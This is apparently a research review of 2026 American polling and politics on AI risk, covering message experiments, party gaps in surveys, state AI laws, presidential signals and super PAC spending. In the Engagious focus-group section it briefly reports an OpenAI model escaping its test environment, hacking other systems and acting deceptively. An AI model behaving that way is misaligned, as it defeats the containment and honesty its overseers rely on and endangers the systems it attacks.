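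The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, has warned against federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI. For Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, it surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them statements by well-known people without naming the speakers:

| Speaker and statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV: people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
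| Senator Josh Hawley: AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI will improve life enormously through scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser: remove red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an investor: developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

For people who think the dangers are exaggerated, science may be a better theme than moral duty. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's statement about science, compared with 31% for Andreessen's about moral duty. But it is easier to agree that engineers should have good morals than that AI undermines America, so the Pope's lead doesn't prove that his argument is the most persuasive. The survey also didn't name the speakers, which removed the cues that might have mattered most in public.

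Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment in which they varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. The researchers warn that people's reports of how they would vote deserve some scepticism.

How a survey question is posed can affect answers more than an argument does. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an organisation that promotes safeguards on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters whether they would ban local data centres. When the only alternative was to allow the centres with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban, but 38% did when the alternative included safety and security requirements (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). This 19-point difference is nearly three times the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement on demand for intervention. Support for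 federal oversight of AI also varied, from 59% to 78% across eight questions. A campaign that tests two messages with different questions may therefore mistake the effect of the questions for the effect of the messages.

### Belief, priority and willingness to act

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction changed what people believed about AI risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that people did not think such messages would move them to act. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different outcomes.

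Beliefs about catastrophe seem fairly easy to shift a little. The randomised studies and the weaker ones found shifts in the same direction, except when counterarguments went unanswered. The size of the shift is less certain, partly because many people seem to have no settled estimate. If people give a different probability of extinction when they press a button than when they type a number, a small rise after an argument may not mean much.

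People can believe that AI threatens humanity without making it a priority when they vote. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because people can care about more than two issues, and some may not take their own answer about extinction seriously. But the result suggests that a campaigner could convince many more people of the risk without making AI decide their votes.

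Few of the experiments measured how much priority people thought AI risk should get. The Harvard event did, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but people could agree without putting AI ahead of anything else. A better test would make people choose between AI and other problems, since those who rejected the 2023 extinction statement most often objected that other problems mattered more.

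Willingness to act is the hardest of the three to change. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs because they expect this to mobilise people. But when Battiston and colleagues offered people a petition, a warning about jobs did not make them more willing to sign. One possible reason, based on Trippenbach's focus groups, is that people cared about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner who uses jobs to win attention would still have to explain why the government should act and what the listener could do to help.

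None of these studies tracked whether people who worry about jobs later come to support measures against catastrophe. Brodeur and his colleagues found that a text about electricity made people warier of AI's effect on humanity, so some worry may carry over from one issue to another. But someone who wants help for displaced workers could be satisfied with retraining and have no interest in inspections of AI models.

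People may support an AI policy without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. Engagious, a research firm that tested messages with American focus groups in 2026, found that participants supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Someone might favour inspectors because they worry about hacking or harm to children, and would not need a long argument about extinction.

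### Experiments before the events of 2026

Hoes and Gilardi finished their fieldwork in June 2024, Battiston and colleagues finished theirs that November, and the AI Impacts polls are also from 2024, so participants had not seen AI agents attack real computer systems or heard the public warnings of September 2026. Their beliefs may have been easier to change because they had thought less about the subject, or harder because the danger still sounded like fiction.

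The Engagious tests offer some evidence on the second possibility. The firm held two rounds of focus groups with conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

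By the second round, in August, more was known about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. The new script described the incident instead of quoting the three company leaders. Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect and says participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

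The firm gives no sample size and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script, adding a concession that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Participants mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. Such films may have helped them interpret the incident, as the idea of runaway technology helped people interpret the accident at Three Mile Island.

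Most participants in the August groups had not heard of the incident before the session. Much of the public may miss news that people inside the dispute regard as a turning point, so the 2024 experiments could still describe many Americans. People who already know about the incident may be less moved by hearing about it again. To find out, researchers could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with headlines about real incidents as well as predictions, and ask participants beforehand which incidents they already know about.

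## Surveys of the party divide over AI risk in the United States

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI both before and after the public warnings of September 2026, and they usually record each person's party. Some polls from 2026 found a party gap of more than 20 percentage points, while others found almost none. Much of this difference comes from what the pollsters asked.

### Republicans were once the more worried party

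Pew asks Americans whether AI's growing presence in everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

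Two polls in September 2026 found much more concern about AI among Democrats than among Republicans. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll taken a few days earlier.

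Other recent surveys found hardly any difference between the parties. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers when asked how risky AI would be for society. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

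The polls also vary in quality. Pew, AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania recruit their panels at random, which makes their samples more trustworthy. YouGov selects from people who have volunteered to take surveys. AIPI, a campaign group, recruits online. *Trump and AI* (2026), another online poll of likely voters, names no sponsor. The 2026 figures for Pew and Annenberg in the table below come from *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respectively.

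Two of the polls compare people by their choice for president in 2024 instead of by party. One is a Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the other is a YouGov poll listed by the campaign group Public Citizen. Democrats gave the answer more often, except where noted in the last column.

| Date | Poll and sample | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
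|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2023 | Pew, adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | – | – | About 15 points (Republicans higher) |
| September 2024 | YouGov, adults | Want more regulation of the AI industry | 83% (Harris supporters) | 66% (Trump supporters) | 17 points |
| June 2025 | Pew, adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
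| 7–16 October 2025 | Eom and colleagues, 2,519 adults | AI will be very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center, 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center, same sample | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 points |
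| 17 February–20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov, 2,177 citizens | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AIPI, 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
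| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| 16 June–19 July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, same sample | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 points |
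| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, same sample | AI is good enough, so pause development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 points |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| 18–21 September 2026 | Economist/YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

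Even the largest of these gaps is less than half the 54 points that separate the parties on whether global warming has begun.

### How much of a gap could be chance

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people and gives a margin of error of 2.9 points. This means that about 95 of 100 such polls would come within 2.9 points of the answer from the whole population. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be smaller:

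1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,140) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The real margin is larger mainly because pollsters weight respondents' answers. If too few young people respond, for example, each one's answer counts for more, so the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The design effect measures this loss of precision. Here it is (2.9 ÷ 2.1)², or about 1.9, so the 2,140 interviews provide about as much information as 1,130 from a simple random sample.

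The gap between the parties is less certain than the overall figure because it depends on two smaller groups, each with its own error. Suppose the poll included 800 Democrats and 800 Republicans, and the design effect was 1.9 for both:

1.96 × √(1.9 × (0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 800 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 800)) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 points

The true gap is therefore probably between 16 and 28 points, and chance alone can't explain it. If a poll of this size found a gap of only 1 or 2 points, the true gap could easily be zero or favour the other party. AIPI's poll had only about 350 people from each party, so its gaps have margins of error of 7 to 10 points. These margins account for chance but not for the effect of leading questions.

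### One sample, many gaps

AIPI asked the same likely voters a long series of questions in June 2026, so neither events nor a change of sample can explain why the gap differs from one answer to the next:

| What AIPI's respondents supported or preferred | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI to China, Russia and other adversaries | 61% | 72% |
| Government safety testing of AI models | 56% | 65% |
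| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% |

The gap between the parties in this poll ranges from 11 points with Republicans higher to 17 points with Democrats higher. A journalist could use the poll to report either that AI unites the parties or that it divides them.

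Questions about principles that hardly anyone opposes, such as having an off switch, can't show a large gap between the parties. Some of AIPI's wording also encourages agreement. One statement combines the claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with the view that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the claim may still agree with the statement, because it sounds odd to say that Congress should ignore a serious risk. The 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans who agreed did not necessarily expect AI to escape control.

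The parties differ more over a ban, which would have real drawbacks. Republicans may have liked the safety tests and reviews partly because AIPI said the federal government was already doing the tests and White House officials were considering the reviews. With a Republican president in office, those descriptions could work as elite cues. But the 9-point Republican lead on testing is within the margin of error, so this explanation may be unnecessary.

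### Regulation and the government in power

The Annenberg surveys found a party gap of more than 20 points on regulation, while AIPI found almost none on formal safety reviews. These results are compatible because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, which in 2026 largely meant judging President Trump's administration. A Republican who wants safety reviews might still be reluctant to say that the administration has done too little.

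*Trump and AI* shows a similar contrast within one sample. Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart on whether safety matters more than innovation, but 86% of Democrats and only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% were unsure about his handling of AI, which suggests that many had not yet connected the issue with him.

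News reports sometimes confuse agreement between majorities of both parties with the absence of a party gap. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* says that the gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing" in Annenberg's spring survey, but the figures it gives, 77% and 53%, are 24 points apart. It contrasts this with gaps of 65 to 76 points on other issues, which come from a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump. On that question, the gap was 65 points for AI, 75 for immigration and 76 for inflation.

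Most people in both parties want more AI regulation, which matters to anyone trying to pass a law. But the 24-point gap between the parties makes it easy for a Republican politician to oppose one.

### Pace, China and particular harms

The question about pace may divide the parties because it involves more than danger. AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to give it to limiting environmental harm.

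A Republican could therefore worry as much as a Democrat about losing control of AI, yet deny that it is developing too fast, because a slower America might fall behind China. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters in Politico's poll were especially likely to care about keeping a lead over other countries. This explanation is plausible, but a better test would be to ask people whether they would want a slowdown if China slowed down too.

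The gap also varies with the kind of harm. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in particular areas over the next ten years. In its summer survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm to the environment (58% and 37%) and jobs (66% and 50%). The differences were smaller for children's safety online (66% and 57%) and personal privacy (74% and 65%). In the spring, 57% of each party expected AI to benefit medical research.

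These differences resemble older disagreements between the parties. YouGov found a similar pattern when it asked about technology in general in early 2026. Democrats were more concerned about its effect on the environment (75%, against 39% of Republicans) and economic inequality (70% against 44%), while Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values (75%, against 63% of Democrats). A campaign focused on AI's energy use may therefore appeal more to Democrats than one about privacy would, even if neither mentions a party.

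### Trust in government and in companies

Trust is where the parties have most clearly changed places. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 → 2026 | Republicans, 2024 → 2026 | All adults, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
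| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% | 62% → 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% | 59% → 59% |

We would expect the change in the first row if people trust the government more when their own party runs it, so it is weak evidence about whether they think AI is dangerous. In the second row, the figure for all adults stayed the same, although the gap between the parties widened.

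Trust in AI regulation also depends on which government would do the regulating. In the 2025 Pew results that Tech Brew describes, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats' lower trust in the United States therefore did not reflect a general distrust of regulation.

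Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their views of individual technology companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the country's most visible brands. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference had grown to 12 points, according to Axios. The differences for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. These are points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with the percentage-point gaps in the other polls.

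Anthropic was an exception, with a difference of only 1 point. It ranked 15th, compared with 68th for OpenAI. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models may have reassured Democrats who distrust the industry, but one year's score isn't enough to establish the cause. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

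Neither party has won the public's trust on AI, and the size of any lead depends on which answers a pollster offers. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, nearly everyone picked one, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Democrats led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), and another 13% volunteered that there was no difference. When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, 39% of adults chose it, compared with 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI.

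Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten in each party said neither was. If people take their opinions from their party's leaders, as Zaller argues, many have not yet heard a clear enough position on AI from them.

### Human survival

Worry that AI could destroy humanity is common on both sides, but people on the left now express it more often. In Politico's poll, 17% of adults said such an outcome was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The table's figures of 70% for Harris voters and 60% for Trump voters combine these three answers. The poll doesn't show what probability either group had in mind, since one person might use "moderate" for a 2% chance and another for a 30% chance.

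If the sample included about 700 voters for each candidate, and weighting had the same effect as in AP-NORC's poll, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. Some difference is likely, but it could be small. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI on the second of the poll's three days, so many of his voters probably answered before hearing his view.

Question wording affects the results more than party does. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll by The Argument earlier that year, 27% of voters said extinction was likely. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

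YouGov has repeatedly asked adults how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and that November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. Concern differed little by ideology that year, at 45% among conservatives and 42% among liberals. By September 2026, it was 44% among conservatives and 61% among liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

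Nearly all the change was among liberals, and there is no sign in the figures that warnings about extinction made conservatives less worried on average. But the figures group people by ideology, not party, and two readings more than three years apart aren't enough to establish when or why liberals changed their minds. YouGov's survey of February and March 2026 had already found Democrats 9 points more concerned than Republicans, though that question was about any technology, not only AI.

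### What the repeated questions show

The gaps of 22 and 24 points from September 2026 were each measured only once. Comparing them with Pew's 1-point gap from 2025 does not show that the parties moved apart within 15 months, because Pew asked about concern and excitement, AP-NORC about pace and YouGov about seriousness. Even two questions on the same subject can differ in ways that affect the results. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Opinion may have been stable, but 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", and they might have divided differently if they had had to choose.

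Repeating the same question gives more reliable evidence of change. Pew's surveys show that by 2025 Republicans were no longer more concerned than Democrats about AI in general, and that the parties' trust in companies diverged between 2024 and 2026. YouGov's surveys show that liberals and conservatives moved apart in their views on AI and human survival.

The Annenberg surveys show no such widening between the spring and summer of 2026. The party gap on regulation went from 24 points to 22, and the gap on whether AI's impact would be negative went from 7 to 5. If the two surveys had used separate samples, the margin of error for a change in the regulation gap would have been about 10 points. It is probably smaller because 1,241 people took part in both, but a 2-point change is still too small to be meaningful.

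Opinion on data centres changed much more. Opposition to building them nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap narrowed slightly. Among people who answered both surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the shift. Both surveys ended before the September warnings. A third round with the same people would help show whether those warnings, and Trump's response to them, affected the parties differently.

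Quinnipiac's polls cover that period in less detail. In late September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings were mostly about catastrophe, so people may have become more worried about humanity without changing their expectations of daily life.

### Age, sex and use of AI

Party is only one way to divide the public, and on some questions it's a minor one. Annenberg's summer survey allows a comparison:

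| Groups compared | Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 41% and 36% | 80% and 58% |
| Aged 18–29 and 65 or over | 47% and 30% | 74% and 70% |
| Never use AI and use it heavily | 54% and 29% | 71% and 63% |

Age and use of AI matter more than party in what people expect from AI, but party matters more in how they judge the government's response to it. Other surveys also find that young adults are more pessimistic than older adults. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 or over. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

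Younger people lean towards the Democrats, so some of the party gap may be a difference between generations. Worries about work may be one reason for younger people's pessimism about AI. Axios reports that 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, who are more likely to have established careers.

Women are somewhat more worried about AI than men. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 51% of women and 45% of men gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings. The difference was larger on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of men and 40% of women supported. Democrats were just as worried about AI's risks as Republicans, but more of them supported the funding (54%, compared with 45% of Republicans).

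In a study from October 2025, Travis M. and colleagues at the website Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 AI-related concerns and found that political alignment had no clear effect on how worried people were overall. Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted noticeably more concern, and even those effects were small. All the personal characteristics together, including politics, age and sex, explained just 8% of the variation in how worried people were.

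The link between using AI and opinions about it is harder to interpret. In Annenberg's survey, people who never used AI were the most pessimistic. But in 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Someone might find a chatbot useful every day and still fear what later systems could do. AI tools were also much less common in 2023, so the users in the two surveys are different groups.

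Neither survey shows that using AI changes people's opinions. People who dislike AI may avoid it, and those who use it differ from those who don't in other ways. In June 2025, for instance, YouGov found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used AI to help write code. Young adults use AI more than older people but are also more pessimistic about it.

### Evidence from other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of people around the world, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about half of Americans, according to Tech Brew. Another 42% of people surveyed worldwide were equally concerned and excited. The survey also found that 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 48% didn't.

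There is less evidence on whether parties outside the United States disagree about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada about AI's economic effects. People fell into four groups, ranging from those who expected AI to help workers and lower prices to those who expected companies to use it to replace staff. These beliefs were related to the parties people already supported. Those who felt threatened preferred policies that would slow or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans, while the optimists preferred retraining and other policies to help workers adapt.

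## How politicians, companies and legislators signal sides on AI

Zaller's model predicts that Americans take their opinions on AI from party leaders, but that requires leaders to signal a position, and for a long time they offered few signals. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March 2026, 20% said Republicans would deal better with AI and 19% said Democrats, while 33% thought neither party was good enough and 24% saw little difference (The Washington Times, 2026). President Trump sent a much clearer signal in September 2026, but some polls had found a large party gap months earlier.

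### Early laws in the states

State legislators were among the first politicians who had to vote on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied what made them split along party lines between 2019 and 2022. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%.

| Legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
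|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points. The differences over police, weapons and formal regulation are larger. The small differences don't prove that the parties agreed. The few legislators who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI.

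Jacobson and colleagues argue that four things can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue is placed in. They traced these through four laws.

In 2019, a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed rules for software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when courts release people without bail, helped write the bill. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a real problem, so supporters argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature unanimously passed a version that required only transparency.

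In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell applicants if AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators considered requiring some employers that used AI in hiring to report applicants' race to the state. The proposal included no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Colorado's legislators split strictly along party lines in 2021 over discrimination by insurers that use AI. Insurance and business groups testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, but no academics testified. In 2022, the legislators debated limits on the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported the limits, only two witnesses opposed them, and some Republicans voted in favour.

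Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a friendly policy area "subsystem shopping". For example, the facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it less like an ordinary fight over crime. The account is plausible, but the two Colorado bills differed in problem, tools, witnesses and policy area, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so they missed any that failed because of partisanship. They suspect some of the early agreement was shallow, with Republicans accepting light rules to avoid heavier ones and Democrats accepting them as a first step.

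None of the four laws was about catastrophe. The danger of losing control of AI doesn't clearly fit any older dispute between the parties, which may be why AIPI found such small party gaps on questions about control. But compulsory inspections would raise the familiar disagreement about how much government should regulate business.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials in the two parties can also move closer together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

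If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, the margin of error for a change in the gap would be about 12 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all the narrowing. However, three-quarters of Democrats already agreed, so their share had less room to rise. Hatz and colleagues also can't rule out that other events during the year caused the narrowing. The second survey ended before President Biden issued his order on AI oversight, so Republicans had not yet seen regulation become one of his policies.

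Officials from the two parties expected AI to have similar effects but disagreed more about what the government should do. The public showed the same pattern in later polls. About half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many might look to party leaders for guidance once those leaders had taken sides.

### Signals from Washington

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, which would have denied some federal money to states that passed them. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The public could see from this that neither party wanted to stop states from acting, but not what senators thought about catastrophe from AI, because a senator could vote that way to protect children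 or states' powers.

Eichen and colleagues had polled the public that April. They describe Democrats and Republicans as agreeing on AI regulation, though 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted it to be strict. They found no significant effect of party after controlling for ideology and other characteristics. But because most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, controlling for ideology can hide much of a party gap.

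The Trump administration, meanwhile, had made clear that it preferred light regulation. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and at a summit in Paris the next month Vice President Vance said he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. That July, the administration published a plan to speed up AI development. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Yet that same month his government banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. A voter who followed this could have concluded that Trump opposed regulation, or that he opposed it except when he saw a threat to national security.

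Trump's position became much more visible in September. After Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and accused Democrats of stoking panic. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he placed these fears alongside climate change and the investigation of his ties to Russia. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, he was moving AI out of a new policy area and into old party disputes. He also told his supporters which side he thought was theirs. By the end of the month, however, he had signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, so people who followed his lead received two different signals in about two weeks.

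### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018, Seth Baum considered whether people would use doubts about superintelligent AI for political ends. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicized scepticism, which people express publicly for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. The same statement can serve both purposes. Politicized scepticism can also be correct, because the distinction concerns the speaker's purpose, not whether the claim is true.

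Baum thought AI companies might copy the tobacco industry and fund doubt if regulation threatened their profits. He gave several reasons why this could work even better for them. Many of the experts who understand AI best also earn their living from it. Plenty of computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, partly because bold predictions had failed and cost the field its funding, so companies could quote sincere sceptics without paying them. Nobody can safely test a superintelligent system to settle the question. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people would look for answers.

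So far, events have only partly matched this forecast. The heads of several leading AI companies publicly warned of the danger instead of denying it. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The best-known doubters included the president, his former AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026).

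Baum had allowed that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid outside rules. Sacks made the related accusation that Amodei wanted regulation because it would hold back newer rivals. Trump made almost the opposite complaint, asking why industry leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them. Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic too, including by having it give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, but requirements that a large company can meet might still keep a small one out of the market.

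Motives are hard to prove, whether someone is warning about AI risk or denying it. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because their internal documents became public, but people judging Huang or Amodei mostly have to rely on the men's public statements and their companies' financial stake in regulation. By Baum's standard, a warning can be as political as a denial if the speaker's real aim is something other than informing people.

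### Money in the 2026 elections

Baum was more accurate about political spending. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

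OpenAI sent the public mixed signals because its president was funding opposition to strict rules while its chief executive called for a slower pace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted it.

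In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that close races had received 5% of the networks' direct spending. The most Leading the Future spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. But in a good year for Democrats, many Republicans in close races would have lost with or without the industry's support.

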